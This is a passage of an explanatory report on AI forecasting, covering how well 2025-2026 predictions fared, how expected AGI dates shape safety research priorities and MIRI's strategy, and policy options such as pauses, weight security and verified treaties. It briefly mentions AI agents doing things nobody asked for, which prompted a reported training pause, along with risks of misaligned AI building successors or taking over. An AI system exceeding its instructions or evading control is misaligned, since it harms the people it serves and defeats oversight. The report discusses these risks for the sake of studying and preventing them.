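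In October 2026, Todd, who makes forecasts for the same expert panel, compared many predictions from the previous eighteen months with the results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI's progress the most. AI experts were closer but also underestimated it. Todd himself had expected faster progress than most, but usually still not fast enough.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
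|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in spring 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
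| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd had put the chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

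Todd explains his errors mainly by saying that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024 and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. He often forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. The panel's spring 2026 forecasts of task length fit this account. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the longest task length at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That amounts to doubling about every seven months, which was METR's historical rate, but the recent rate was roughly twice as fast. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

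Some recent forecasts were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked predictions for the end of 2025 from a separate survey. The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Forecasts for two tests of research engineering and software repair were also close, but the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low.

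Some of that accuracy came from late information. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, had already beaten the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. The forecasts went from bad to good because of that one announcement, which suggests that the forecasters could extend a trend but could not foresee a new method.

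### Forecasts that came too early

Company leaders mostly expected advances too soon, though they were off by less than their critics tend to assume. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

Bolder claims have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026, and four of them had failed:

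- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to write 90% of code by late 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

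The correct prediction was of the Olympiad gold medal. The score of one in five is low partly because the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are more likely than most to be wrong. The site also counts near misses the same as wild ones. By late 2026 AI was writing almost all the code at many companies, so Amodei was early by perhaps a year. Hinton was wrong about radiologists. AI did become good at reading scans, but radiologists do much else, and hospitals still train them.

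Whether a forecast seems right can also depend on how people remember it. In 2025, a reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* recalled that Amodei had predicted something much like AGI within two or three years, and said that most of that time had passed. But in the August 2023 interview where he made the prediction, Amodei described a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person over an hour or so of conversation, and that forecast was about right.

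The leaders' forecasts for AGI itself can't be checked yet. 80,000 Hours (2026), an organisation that gives career advice and covers AI, reports that in early 2025 Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a data centre" within two to three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Nobody knows whether Todd's rule also holds for longer forecasts, but if it does, what Amodei predicted should arrive between 2027 and 2034.

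Forecasters have also overcorrected. During 2025, the expected date for strong AGI on Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033, as people decided that the gains from reasoning models would not carry over to messier work and would be expensive to repeat. The AI Futures Project also pushed back its dates that year. Then progress sped up, and in 2026 many of the same people brought their dates forward again.

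Predictions of quick effects on the economy have a worse record than predictions about AI benchmarks. In an earlier Metaculus tournament, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computation, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. A decade later, more Americans had jobs than in 2013. Most forecasters on Todd's panel correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by late 2026.

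Revenue is a partial exception, since it exceeded even an aggressive scenario. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may prove too high, and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an October report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

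### What a two-year miss implies about a date decades away

Suppose a member of the panel expected AGI in 2050 and also made Todd's FrontierMath forecasts in August 2025. AI reached the score forecast for 2030 about four years early, or about five times as fast as expected. How far should this panelist move their AGI date?

The same FrontierMath result is consistent with three different dates for a forecaster who had expected AGI in 2050. If AI has simply had a head start, the forecaster should subtract four years and say 2046. If progress toward AGI is ahead of expectations by the same multiple as progress on FrontierMath, the remaining 25 years become five, and the forecast should move to 2030. If AGI depends on abilities that FrontierMath doesn't measure, such as learning on the job or handling objects, the forecast should stay at 2050.

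The 2016 survey gives some reason to think that different AI abilities progress at different rates. Researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay in about ten years, fold laundry in about six and play Angry Birds as well as the best players in about three. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed all 32 of the survey's milestones soon after ChatGPT appeared and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. But AI was already writing the essays, years ahead of schedule, while laundry and Angry Birds were overdue. Errors in opposite directions can average out, and nobody knows which kind of milestone better predicts AGI.

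The recent misses are also closer to one mistake than to several, because they partly share a cause. Scores in mathematics and programming, and the length of tasks that models could complete, all rose partly because companies had learned to train reasoning models. A forecaster who missed that development would get all of them wrong.

Accuracy about near dates is some reason to trust a forecaster's distant ones, which counts against the superforecasters here. Their reputation rests on questions about world events that mostly resolve within a year or so, and even their short-range AI forecasts were worse than the experts'. But nobody has shown that skill at either kind of question carries over to forecasts about 2050. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) raises a similar problem about AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Researchers still have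 to find out how quickly that success fades on less ordinary ones.

The recent record is a good reason to forecast earlier dates for AI that excels at work with checkable answers. It is a weaker reason to forecast earlier dates for AI that can do everything, and weaker still for a transformed economy, since forecasts of little economic change by 2026 were accurate.

### Scoring a hundred-year forecast

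A hundred-year forecast can be proved wrong early, as Hut's was for Go, but it can't be proved right until its date arrives. People have been forecasting human-level AI for only about seventy years, so none of the hundred-year forecasts has reached its date. By the time one does, its author will be dead and its terms may have changed meaning. Even the Metaculus question about mathematics doesn't close until 2070.

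The years before a forecast's deadline provide a little evidence about whether the forecast is right. If two people in 1965 had each assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI, one with a median twenty years away and the other with a median a hundred years away, the chance of reaching 2026 without AGI would be 12% on the shorter forecast and 66% on the longer one. Six decades without AGI, including the period when AI forecasts lost their credibility, therefore favour the longer forecast by a factor of only about five and a half.

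If AGI then arrived in 2027, that advantage would almost vanish. The chance of arrival in exactly that year is 0.41% on the shorter view and 0.45% on the longer one. These figures are close because the longer view makes the six decades without AGI more likely, but makes arrival in any given year about five times less likely.

Forecasts are easier to score when they include probabilities for nearer dates, as the 2022 tournament required. If Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists, the AI specialists will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did (9% against 1%). If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the correct outcome only 1.09 times the probability that the specialists did (99% against 91%). It would take about 26 independent results of the second kind to outweigh one of the first.

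## How the expected date changes research priorities

Researchers who want advanced AI to turn out well have to choose their work before anyone knows which forecast is right. They shouldn't start a five-year doctorate to prepare for AI if they are certain it will match experts in three years, and they have little reason to study the models of 2026 if they are certain that will take a century. Most are certain of neither, so they need a way to choose that accounts for all the possible dates.

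### The expected value of a project

The standard method is to multiply the chance of each date by the good the project would do if AI came then, and add up the results:

value of a project = sum over all dates of (chance of that date × good done if AI comes then)

Suppose AI has a 40% chance of arriving within 10 years, a 35% chance of arriving in 10 to 40 years, and a 25% chance of arriving later or never. A quick project, such as testing current models for dangerous behaviour, does 1 unit of good if AI arrives within 10 years, but only 0.3 units otherwise, because much of the work will be out of date. A slow project, such as developing a new mathematical theory, does no good if AI arrives within 10 years and 1 unit of good otherwise.

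| Project | Within 10 years (40%) | 10 to 40 years (35%) | Later or never (25%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Slow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

The slow project is slightly better. But if two percentage points of probability move from the middle period to the first, the quick project is better, by 0.59 to 0.58. The projects are equally good when the chance of arrival within ten years is about 41%.

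The ranking is just as sensitive to what counts as doing good. In the table, the slow project gets full credit even if AI never comes. If 10 of the last 25 percentage points mean "never", and neither project is worth anything in that case, the quick project ranks higher, at 0.55 to 0.50.

The median date alone isn't enough to choose between the quick project and the slow one. Two forecasters could both put the median 20 years away but spread the probability differently. If one gives a 45% chance of arrival in the first ten years and 5% in the next ten, that forecaster should choose the quick project, which has an expected value of 0.62 against 0.55 for the slow one. If the other gives 10% and 40%, that forecaster should choose the slow project, which has an expected value of 0.90 against 0.37 for the quick one.

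The median does decide the matter for people who think the yearly chance is constant:

| Chance each year | Median date | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years away | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 3% | 23 years away | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 5.2% | 13 years away | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 7 years away | 0.76 | 0.35 |

People who put the chance of a singularity at 1% a year and those who put it at 3% have median dates almost half a century apart, yet both should choose the slow project. Their disagreement matters more for work that takes several decades. A project that produces results only after forty years keeps 67% of its value at 1% a year and 30% at 3%.

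### Ord's case for leaving direct research until later

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) considers when it is most useful to work on reducing existential risks, which are those that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Ord took AI to be one of these risks, and surveys at the time suggested that human-level AI was about 25 to 35 years away.

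Ord's main reason for waiting was "nearsightedness", meaning that people see distant dangers less clearly. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safe may discover that the danger comes from another kind, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought research on a specific danger in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

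Some other work is worth more when done early. The sooner a movement heading in the wrong direction is corrected, the less effort it wastes. Training is also more useful early in a career, because there are more years left to use it. Above all, early work can attract more workers. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement might well produce a hundred hours of later work.

If the movement grows by 20% a year, one hour spent recruiting produces about a hundred hours of work after 25 years, six after ten years, and fewer than two after three years. The argument for recruiting first therefore becomes much weaker as AI gets closer.

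Ord gave "serial depth" as one reason to start some direct research early. Some work has to happen in order, as builders must finish one storey of a tower before starting the next, and adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. He was least sure of this point, because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most.

In 2014 he recommended spending more of the following decade on setting the course, training and growth, and more of the decades after that on specific dangers. That first decade is now over. The main survey estimate he used in 2014 was 2040, then 26 years away. His 2026 median for transformative AI, a slightly different event, is 2038, only 12 years away. The expected date has barely moved but the time left has more than halved, so by his reasoning direct research on specific dangers should now get a much larger share of the effort.

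### Cotton-Barratt's model

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague of Ord's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought uncertainty about the date was a reason to do more direct research early. If the danger arrives in five years, only people already working on it can prepare, whereas if it arrives in forty, people will have decades to do so. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work for AI that comes within 20 years ("soon") with work for AI that comes in 20 to 70 years ("later").

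He started from the fact that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. It might take ten years of one researcher's time or ten thousand. If all orders of magnitude seem about equally likely, going from 10 researcher-years to 100 raises the chance of success as much as going from 100 to 1,000. One more researcher-year therefore raises it a tenth as much when the total is ten times as large.

The value of work on "soon", divided by the value of work on "later", is then the product of three ratios:

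- how likely "soon" is, compared with "later"
- how useful present work is for "soon", compared with "later"
- how much work "later" will receive in total, compared with "soon".

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the institute. Their median estimate made early AI only 0.22 times as likely as later AI, but multiplying by the medians for the other two factors (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3) made extra work on early AI come out about three times as valuable.

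That calculation assumes that present work has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and the field grows exponentially. Someone who makes the field 1% larger today then makes it 1% larger at every later date, and a 1% increase adds the same chance of success whenever AI comes, so the time remaining does not affect the result. The only advantage of "soon" is then that it had received about a third as much work by 2015. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on "later" is about one and a half times as valuable as work on "soon".

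The individual estimates differed so much that the medians aren't very informative. In the first calculation, taking the lowest estimate of each ratio gives 0.12, and taking the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that work on the two cases was of broadly similar value and that early AI probably deserved more attention than it was getting.

If his colleagues had thought the two cases equally likely, their other medians would have given 15 and 3, so both calculations would have favoured early AI. Many forecasters in 2026 would put the odds of early AI at even or better. But far more people are preparing for early AI now than in 2015, so the other ratios have probably fallen.

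He also suspected that fear of embarrassment kept people from preparing for an early singularity. If someone spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance, then in 99 cases out of 100 the work will look like a waste, even if it was a good bet.

### Whether early arrival is neglected or out of reach

The figure of 10 in Cotton-Barratt's first calculation represents neglectedness. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each person's work matters more.

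One reply is that if AI comes very soon, nobody may be able to do much about it. Suppose an extra researcher is ten times as useful in the early case because the problem is more neglected, but research can change the outcome in only one early case out of twenty, compared with half of the later cases. The two effects then cancel. The reply is stronger if the research has to be done in successive steps. If those steps take ten years and AI arrives in three, an extra researcher adds nothing, however neglected the problem is.

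Mowshowitz (2026), who takes a date of 2027 seriously, wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he had not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. This is a reason to favour work that might gain time over research that assumes a good outcome is possible by then.

If AI comes soon, researchers also have the advantage of already knowing which companies will probably build it, roughly what methods they will use and which politicians will be in office. The reply leaves this out, but Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, a blog post by tlevin, cites it as a reason, besides neglectedness, to give more weight to work on early AI.

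In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor compared full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. They accept that the earliest case is the most neglected, but point out that later dates give the number of people who care about AI risk more time to grow. The effective altruism community, which supplies many of those people, has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, it would be two to six times as large after eight more years.

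They add that preventing an AI takeover is worth less if people would then waste the future it saves. They separately estimated how good the future would be without a takeover, considering dangers such as a small group seizing power. Taylor estimated that it would be 29% better in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, and MacAskill estimated 54%. A project aimed at 2027 would therefore have to reduce the risk of takeover by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to do as much good as a one-point reduction in 2035.

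Experienced researchers who can start at once may well meet that standard, so MacAskill and Taylor think they should focus on the early end of a range of two to ten years. They think funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on new projects before 2027. People trying to improve the world after a safe transition should, in their view, mostly plan for 2045. The numbers only weakly support this advice, since they say that estimates made on a different day could easily have ranked the cases differently. But their argument that different resources suit different dates doesn't depend on the exact figures.

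### Whether to take a master's degree

Multiplier shows with an example how much the answer can depend on neglectedness. A student is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make each later year of work 40% more useful until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, both options are worth the same, because five years of work at 1.4 times the usual value equal seven years at the usual value.

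tlevin divides the importance of the decisions that will shape AI's effects among three periods instead of using a single date. The division comes from Ryan Greenblatt, who puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% later. Through 2036, the student who skips the degree scores 15 + 45 = 60. The student who takes it scores nothing before 2029 but 1.4 times as much from 2029 to 2036, and the total of 1.4 × 45 = 63 is slightly higher.

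But tlevin also thinks work before 2029 may do three times as much good as work in the next eight years. With that multiplier, the student who skips the degree gets 90 and the one who takes it gets 63. The multiplier of 3 is a rough guess, adapted from a staff survey that asked a slightly different question. Its imprecision hardly matters for this student, because skipping the degree is better at any multiplier above 1.2. A student who expected the degree to double the value of later work should still take it unless the multiplier was above 3.

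In his Forethought essay, Ord makes a similar calculation about writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, which he used to think was too long. But he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. It is still the better choice if, were AI not to arrive first, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast gave a 63% chance of top-expert-dominating AI by January 2033. Under that forecast, a project due that month would have to do about 2.7 times as much good as the quick one.

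People's options often differ by more than that. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years would still find it the best about half the time after allowing for AI's arrival. He adds in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that people are too afraid of feeling foolish if AI makes years of their work obsolete, because a good bet can still lose. Cotton-Barratt makes the same point about embarrassment, but Ord uses it to argue against short projects.

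### Dividing the work among many people

A research field can divide its people among many projects, though each person usually has to choose one. Suppose each kind of project has diminishing returns, so that four times as many people do only twice as much good. With the values from the first example, 0.58 for quick projects and 0.60 for slow ones, the best division puts 48% of people on quick projects and 52% on slow ones. If the chance of arrival within ten years rises to 45%, the best division becomes 56% and 44%. Only about one person in twelve across the field should then switch to quick projects, even though the same change in the odds would reverse the choice of a person deciding alone.

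Mowshowitz calls a plan bad if it needs more time than we would have if AI arrived in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case AI takes longer. This test is sensible for a government or a funder, but too strict for a single researcher. Ord prefers that people specialize, with some preparing for each plausible date. He thinks governments do too little about the possibility that AI arrives early, and that people already working on AI safety may be doing too little work that takes five years or more.

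Specialization works only if someone keeps track of which researchers are preparing for which dates. If every researcher responds to the same forecast by separately switching to quick projects, few will be left to prepare for later dates.

### How long different kinds of research take

Work on current models can produce useful results within months. Researchers test how models behave, build systems to detect sabotage, or use a weaker model they trust to check a stronger one. If dangerous AI systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble the models being studied now, but they may not if they arrive in 2035. Nine years before Ord wrote his essay, nobody had published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

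Companies may also use AI for safety research. MacAskill and Taylor think this could be a good use of very large sums, since a funder can pay for many more copies of an AI researcher at once, without hiring and training people. The plan depends on a period in which AI is good enough to do the research and still under human control. The length of that period may matter more to the plan than the date when AI automates research. The estimates of how quickly software would improve after automation ranged from explosive growth to a slowdown, so the period could last anywhere from months to decades.

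Training people takes longer, though a mentoring programme may take only three months, while a doctorate takes around five years. If a mentor gives up three months of research to train someone who then works half as productively, the new researcher makes up the loss in six months, so the mentoring is worthwhile under almost any forecast in this report. Recruiting secondary-school students makes little sense if the singularity is expected in 2027, but may make a lot of sense if it is expected in 2045.

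Building a new field takes longest, as Ord's examples show. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years before writing the essay, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. Giving What We Can, the charity pledge organisation that Ord and MacAskill started in 2009, took 17 years to pass 10,000 members. Both succeeded, and counting the new fields and organisations that failed would lower the average return.

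Saving money to spend later is another slow strategy, and it has its own risks. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* recommends spending more now. It estimates that funding linked to effective altruism grew by about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, but one of the funders it names, the FTX Foundation, collapsed in late 2022 with the cryptocurrency exchange that paid for it.

Mathematical theory and philosophy may need decades, but Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that they are still worth working on if AI comes soon. In his view, even a hopelessly incomplete theory could direct capable AI systems towards the right questions, and without one people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. A researcher could then do something useful in two years on a problem that people alone would need fifty to solve.

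Nesov's argument is stronger for mathematics than for philosophy. Computers can check proofs, and AI has already solved problems that people had worked on for generations. But METR found AI worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and deciding which theorems would make AI safe is partly a philosophical question. If people can't tell whether an AI has completed their theory correctly, it may give them a version that is convincing but wrong.

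### MIRI's move from theory to public persuasion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has worked on this problem longer than almost anyone and has changed its plans several times. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) listed them:

| Period | Main effort |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible |
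| From about 2003 | Work out how to make such AI safe |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Build communities and fields concerned with existential risk |
| From 2013 | Mathematical theory, and help for the new field of AI safety |
| 2017 to 2020 | Alignment research that relied more on engineering |
| 2021 to 2022 | Look for more promising plans |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

The mathematical theory was called "agent foundations". It covers basic questions about any system that pursues goals, such as how the system should reason about itself and whether it would keep the same goals as it grew more capable. Agent foundations is part of alignment research, the wider effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

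Expected dates affected MIRI's plans well before 2023. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that MIRI's research staff considered AGI before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. They therefore paid more attention to their relationships with the leading AI researchers of the day, who would matter most if AGI came early.

By autumn 2023 the expected dates were much nearer. In a poll of most MIRI researchers, the median expected wait for AGI was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one person answering 52. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, a nine-year median means that research needing ten more years keeps 46% of its value, and research needing thirty keeps only 10%.

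The dates were only part of the reason. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) cited growing pessimism that anyone would solve alignment in time, and more hope that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Much of the pessimism came from how MIRI's own research had gone. In December 2020, three years before the poll, Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI began cutting back its alignment research around then (MIRI, 2024).

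The hope arose in 2023 because, after ChatGPT appeared, politicians and ordinary people took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of, which is all an expected-value comparison requires.

A successful halt would also change the odds of each date, which the simple formula treats as fixed. In the first example, the slow project is worth 0.60 because AI has a 40% chance of arriving too soon. If a campaign had a 10% chance of delaying those early arrivals past the ten-year mark, the slow project would be worth 0.64. MIRI's plan depends on this effect. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to stop building more powerful AI, use the time to make humans more intelligent, and leave alignment to those smarter humans. That would probably take decades, so MIRI still relies on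 slow work, but only after a halt has made time for it.

Some objections had little to do with dates. One staff member wrote in the strategy update that MIRI was better suited to research than to persuasion in the medium and long term, and should do technical work that would support safety standards. A commenter on the update predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

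Changing course also used up research time. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, abramdemski (2024) wrote that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team after a process that took up much of his research time in the first half of the year. According to MIRI, the researchers left at the end of June 2024 to continue independently. Meanwhile, ALTER (2024), a research group in Israel, was hiring people for related mathematical work through its American sister project. The field therefore lost less theoretical research than MIRI did. But a scattered team is hard to reassemble, which will matter most if AI takes thirty years.

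By the end of 2025, MIRI had about seven people working on communication, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and a second team working on governance (MIRI, 2025). It still supported a small amount of alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had become a bestseller, and MIRI reported that members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking. Its winter fundraiser raised $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a target of $6 million. None of this shows whether a halt is more likely, and MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence.

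### Stanford's One Hundred Year Study

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence takes almost the opposite approach. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, and his wife Mary funded it in 2014. A standing committee appoints a new panel of experts about every five years to assess the state of AI and its effects on society, and the university intends to continue the study for at least a century.

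The study doesn't depend on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Each panel starts from what its members can see at the time, which largely avoids Ord's problem of nearsightedness. Despite the study's name, the first panel looked only fourteen years ahead. Its 2016 report described how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, in areas such as transport, health care and policing. The panel saw no sign that AI was an imminent threat to humanity.

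A hundred years of reports would be especially useful if AI developed slowly. Later panels could check earlier panels' work, and historians would have a record written by people who didn't know what came next. If the yearly chance of AGI is 1%, about 12 of the first 20 reports should appear before AGI arrives. That number falls to about six at 3% a year and to between one and two at 10%.

Five years is a long gap between Stanford's reports if AI develops quickly. The second came out in September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT. METR found that the length of tasks AI can finish has historically doubled every 210 days, a rate that would multiply it about 400 times in five years. Sarma and colleagues warn in their RAND review that even annual assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities appear in the late 2020s. Stanford could keep its century-long plan and still publish short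 updates whenever the evidence changed sharply. These updates would take little work and would make the study far more useful if transformative AI arrived sooner than a hundred years from now.

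## How the expected date changes policy

A report from Stanford does little harm if it comes at the wrong time, because nobody has to act on it. Laws and treaties are binding, and some take a decade to agree, so a government has to consider whether a measure will work in time and what burden it will impose if AI comes much later than expected.

Many people argue that governments should plan for early AI because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues give both sides. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s, before governments are ready, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, the early effort will still have produced useful expertise and testing. But bad early rules do harm that is hard to see, such as preventing research and burdening small companies that can't afford to comply. And anyone can point to a small chance of catastrophe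 to defend almost any expense. The argument for preparing early is therefore strong for cheap measures and much weaker for expensive ones.

The lead times in this table are rough:

| Measure | Time to take effect | AI in 2 years | AI in 25 years | AI in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in frontier AI | Weeks to months | Gains time, if companies obey | Ends too early, or lasts for decades | Gives up decades of benefits for little safety |
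| Security for model weights | Months to years | Partly ready | Ready, if companies keep it up | Prevents ordinary theft |
| Standards and expert agencies | 1 to 5 years | Partly ready | Ready | Useful if they keep good staff |
| Treaty with verification | 2 to 10 years | Too late without a pause | Ready and tested | Needs new methods for new hardware |
| Social insurance and education | 5 to 20 years | Mostly too late | Ready | Useful for other reasons |

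### Toner's argument about long forecasts

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says that before ChatGPT, people who disagreed about the date had good reason to disagree about policy too. Those with short forecasts thought preparing could take years or decades, so work should start at once. Those with longer forecasts preferred to address existing problems such as bias and surveillance.

Toner argued that by 2025 the forecasts of company leaders and well-known sceptics had converged on a range of roughly three to twenty years. Even those who forecast twenty years can no longer use the date as a reason to do nothing, because some of the preparation takes that long. She wanted better ways to measure and control AI, independent bodies to check companies' claims, more technical staff in government and international agreement about safety.

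People who expect AI in a century fall outside her range, but her argument still partly applies to them. If a century forecast means a constant 0.7% chance a year, there is a 13% chance that AI comes within twenty years. Governments prepare for less likely disasters than that. At 3% a year, the chance within twenty years is 46%. Both figures justify paying for measurement and expertise, but neither alone justifies stopping AI development now.

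### A pause, and security for model weights

The AI Futures Project wants the whole AI industry to pause now and governments to follow with an international agreement. Failing that, it wants companies to "pace" development by deliberately limiting how fast the best models improve. In the November post that forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, Lifland and colleagues argued that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that people would be in "an extremely bad position" if a company used a misaligned one to build its successors.

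A single company can pause quickly. When Parekh (2026) wrote *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* in late September, OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July, amid many incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had asked for. Getting every company to stop is harder, because each one falls behind if its rivals continue.

The expected date affects the case for a pause more than the case for any other measure in the table. If the chance of the singularity is 1% a year, there is a 2% chance that a two-year pause starting today would cover the time when it would otherwise have come. At 3% a year, the chance is 6%. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, a superhuman AI researcher would probably have arrived within those two years without a pause. People who expect the singularity in decades or a century should therefore mostly agree that a short pause now is unlikely to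 be worthwhile, unless it gives time to prepare something that lasts.

Better security at AI companies is useful at almost any date. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) reports a related warning from Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, that a developer can't remove the danger of a system by switching it off if rivals have already stolen it. Poor security therefore weakens a pause or a treaty. If superhuman AI is decades away, today's weights will be worthless by then, but companies will have learned how to protect valuable ones.

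### Treaties and verification

Treaties take years to negotiate and bring into force. American and Soviet negotiators put forward drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1965, countries began signing it in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. At a similar pace, an AI treaty drafted today would take effect around 2031.

Part of the delay comes from verification, because each side needs to check that the other is complying without learning too many of its secrets. Toby Ord gave Wiblin a Cold War example. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets, and somebody eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people come up with such ideas only after working on a problem for a long time.

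Methods for verifying AI agreements need similar work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) describes workable ways to check some kinds of agreement, but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. It also finds that near-term research could reduce the cost and security worries of later agreements. A government that doesn't want a treaty in 2026 could still sensibly pay for this research, since it is cheap compared with a treaty and would be useful if the government changed its mind.

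Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, from MIRI's governance team, have drafted an agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous AI research, but let people keep using current AI systems that are safe. The restrictions would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe, which could take decades.

### Plan A

The best-known proposal for delaying superintelligence is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the plan, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan is a recommendation, whereas the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the forecasters think people can't prevent superintelligence altogether but can slow it down until the world is ready.

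*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a deal between two governments that is meant to work even if they don't trust each other. They track 98.5% of AI chips and put them in data centres that each side can audit. The technology for this takes one or two years to develop. Under the plan, AI advances quickly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, development stops at about the level of a human genius while researchers work on alignment, and afterwards people put millions of genius-level AIs to work. The plan assumes it would take about ten years for someone to build enough untracked computing power to evade the rules.

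A government that secretly gathered all the untracked chips would have about one sixty-sixth of the monitored data centres' computing power. That is probably too little to win an open race, but a secret project could catch up while everyone else had stopped. A commenter on Forethought's critique of the plan asks how quickly a side that broke the deal could gain a decisive advantage. Inspectors would have to discover the cheating before then.

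In Plan A's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling every 16 months, so the plan is far from a halt. Anyone who expects factories, electricity and regulation to slow AI's effects will find such fast growth hard to believe, even if AI improves as the plan describes.

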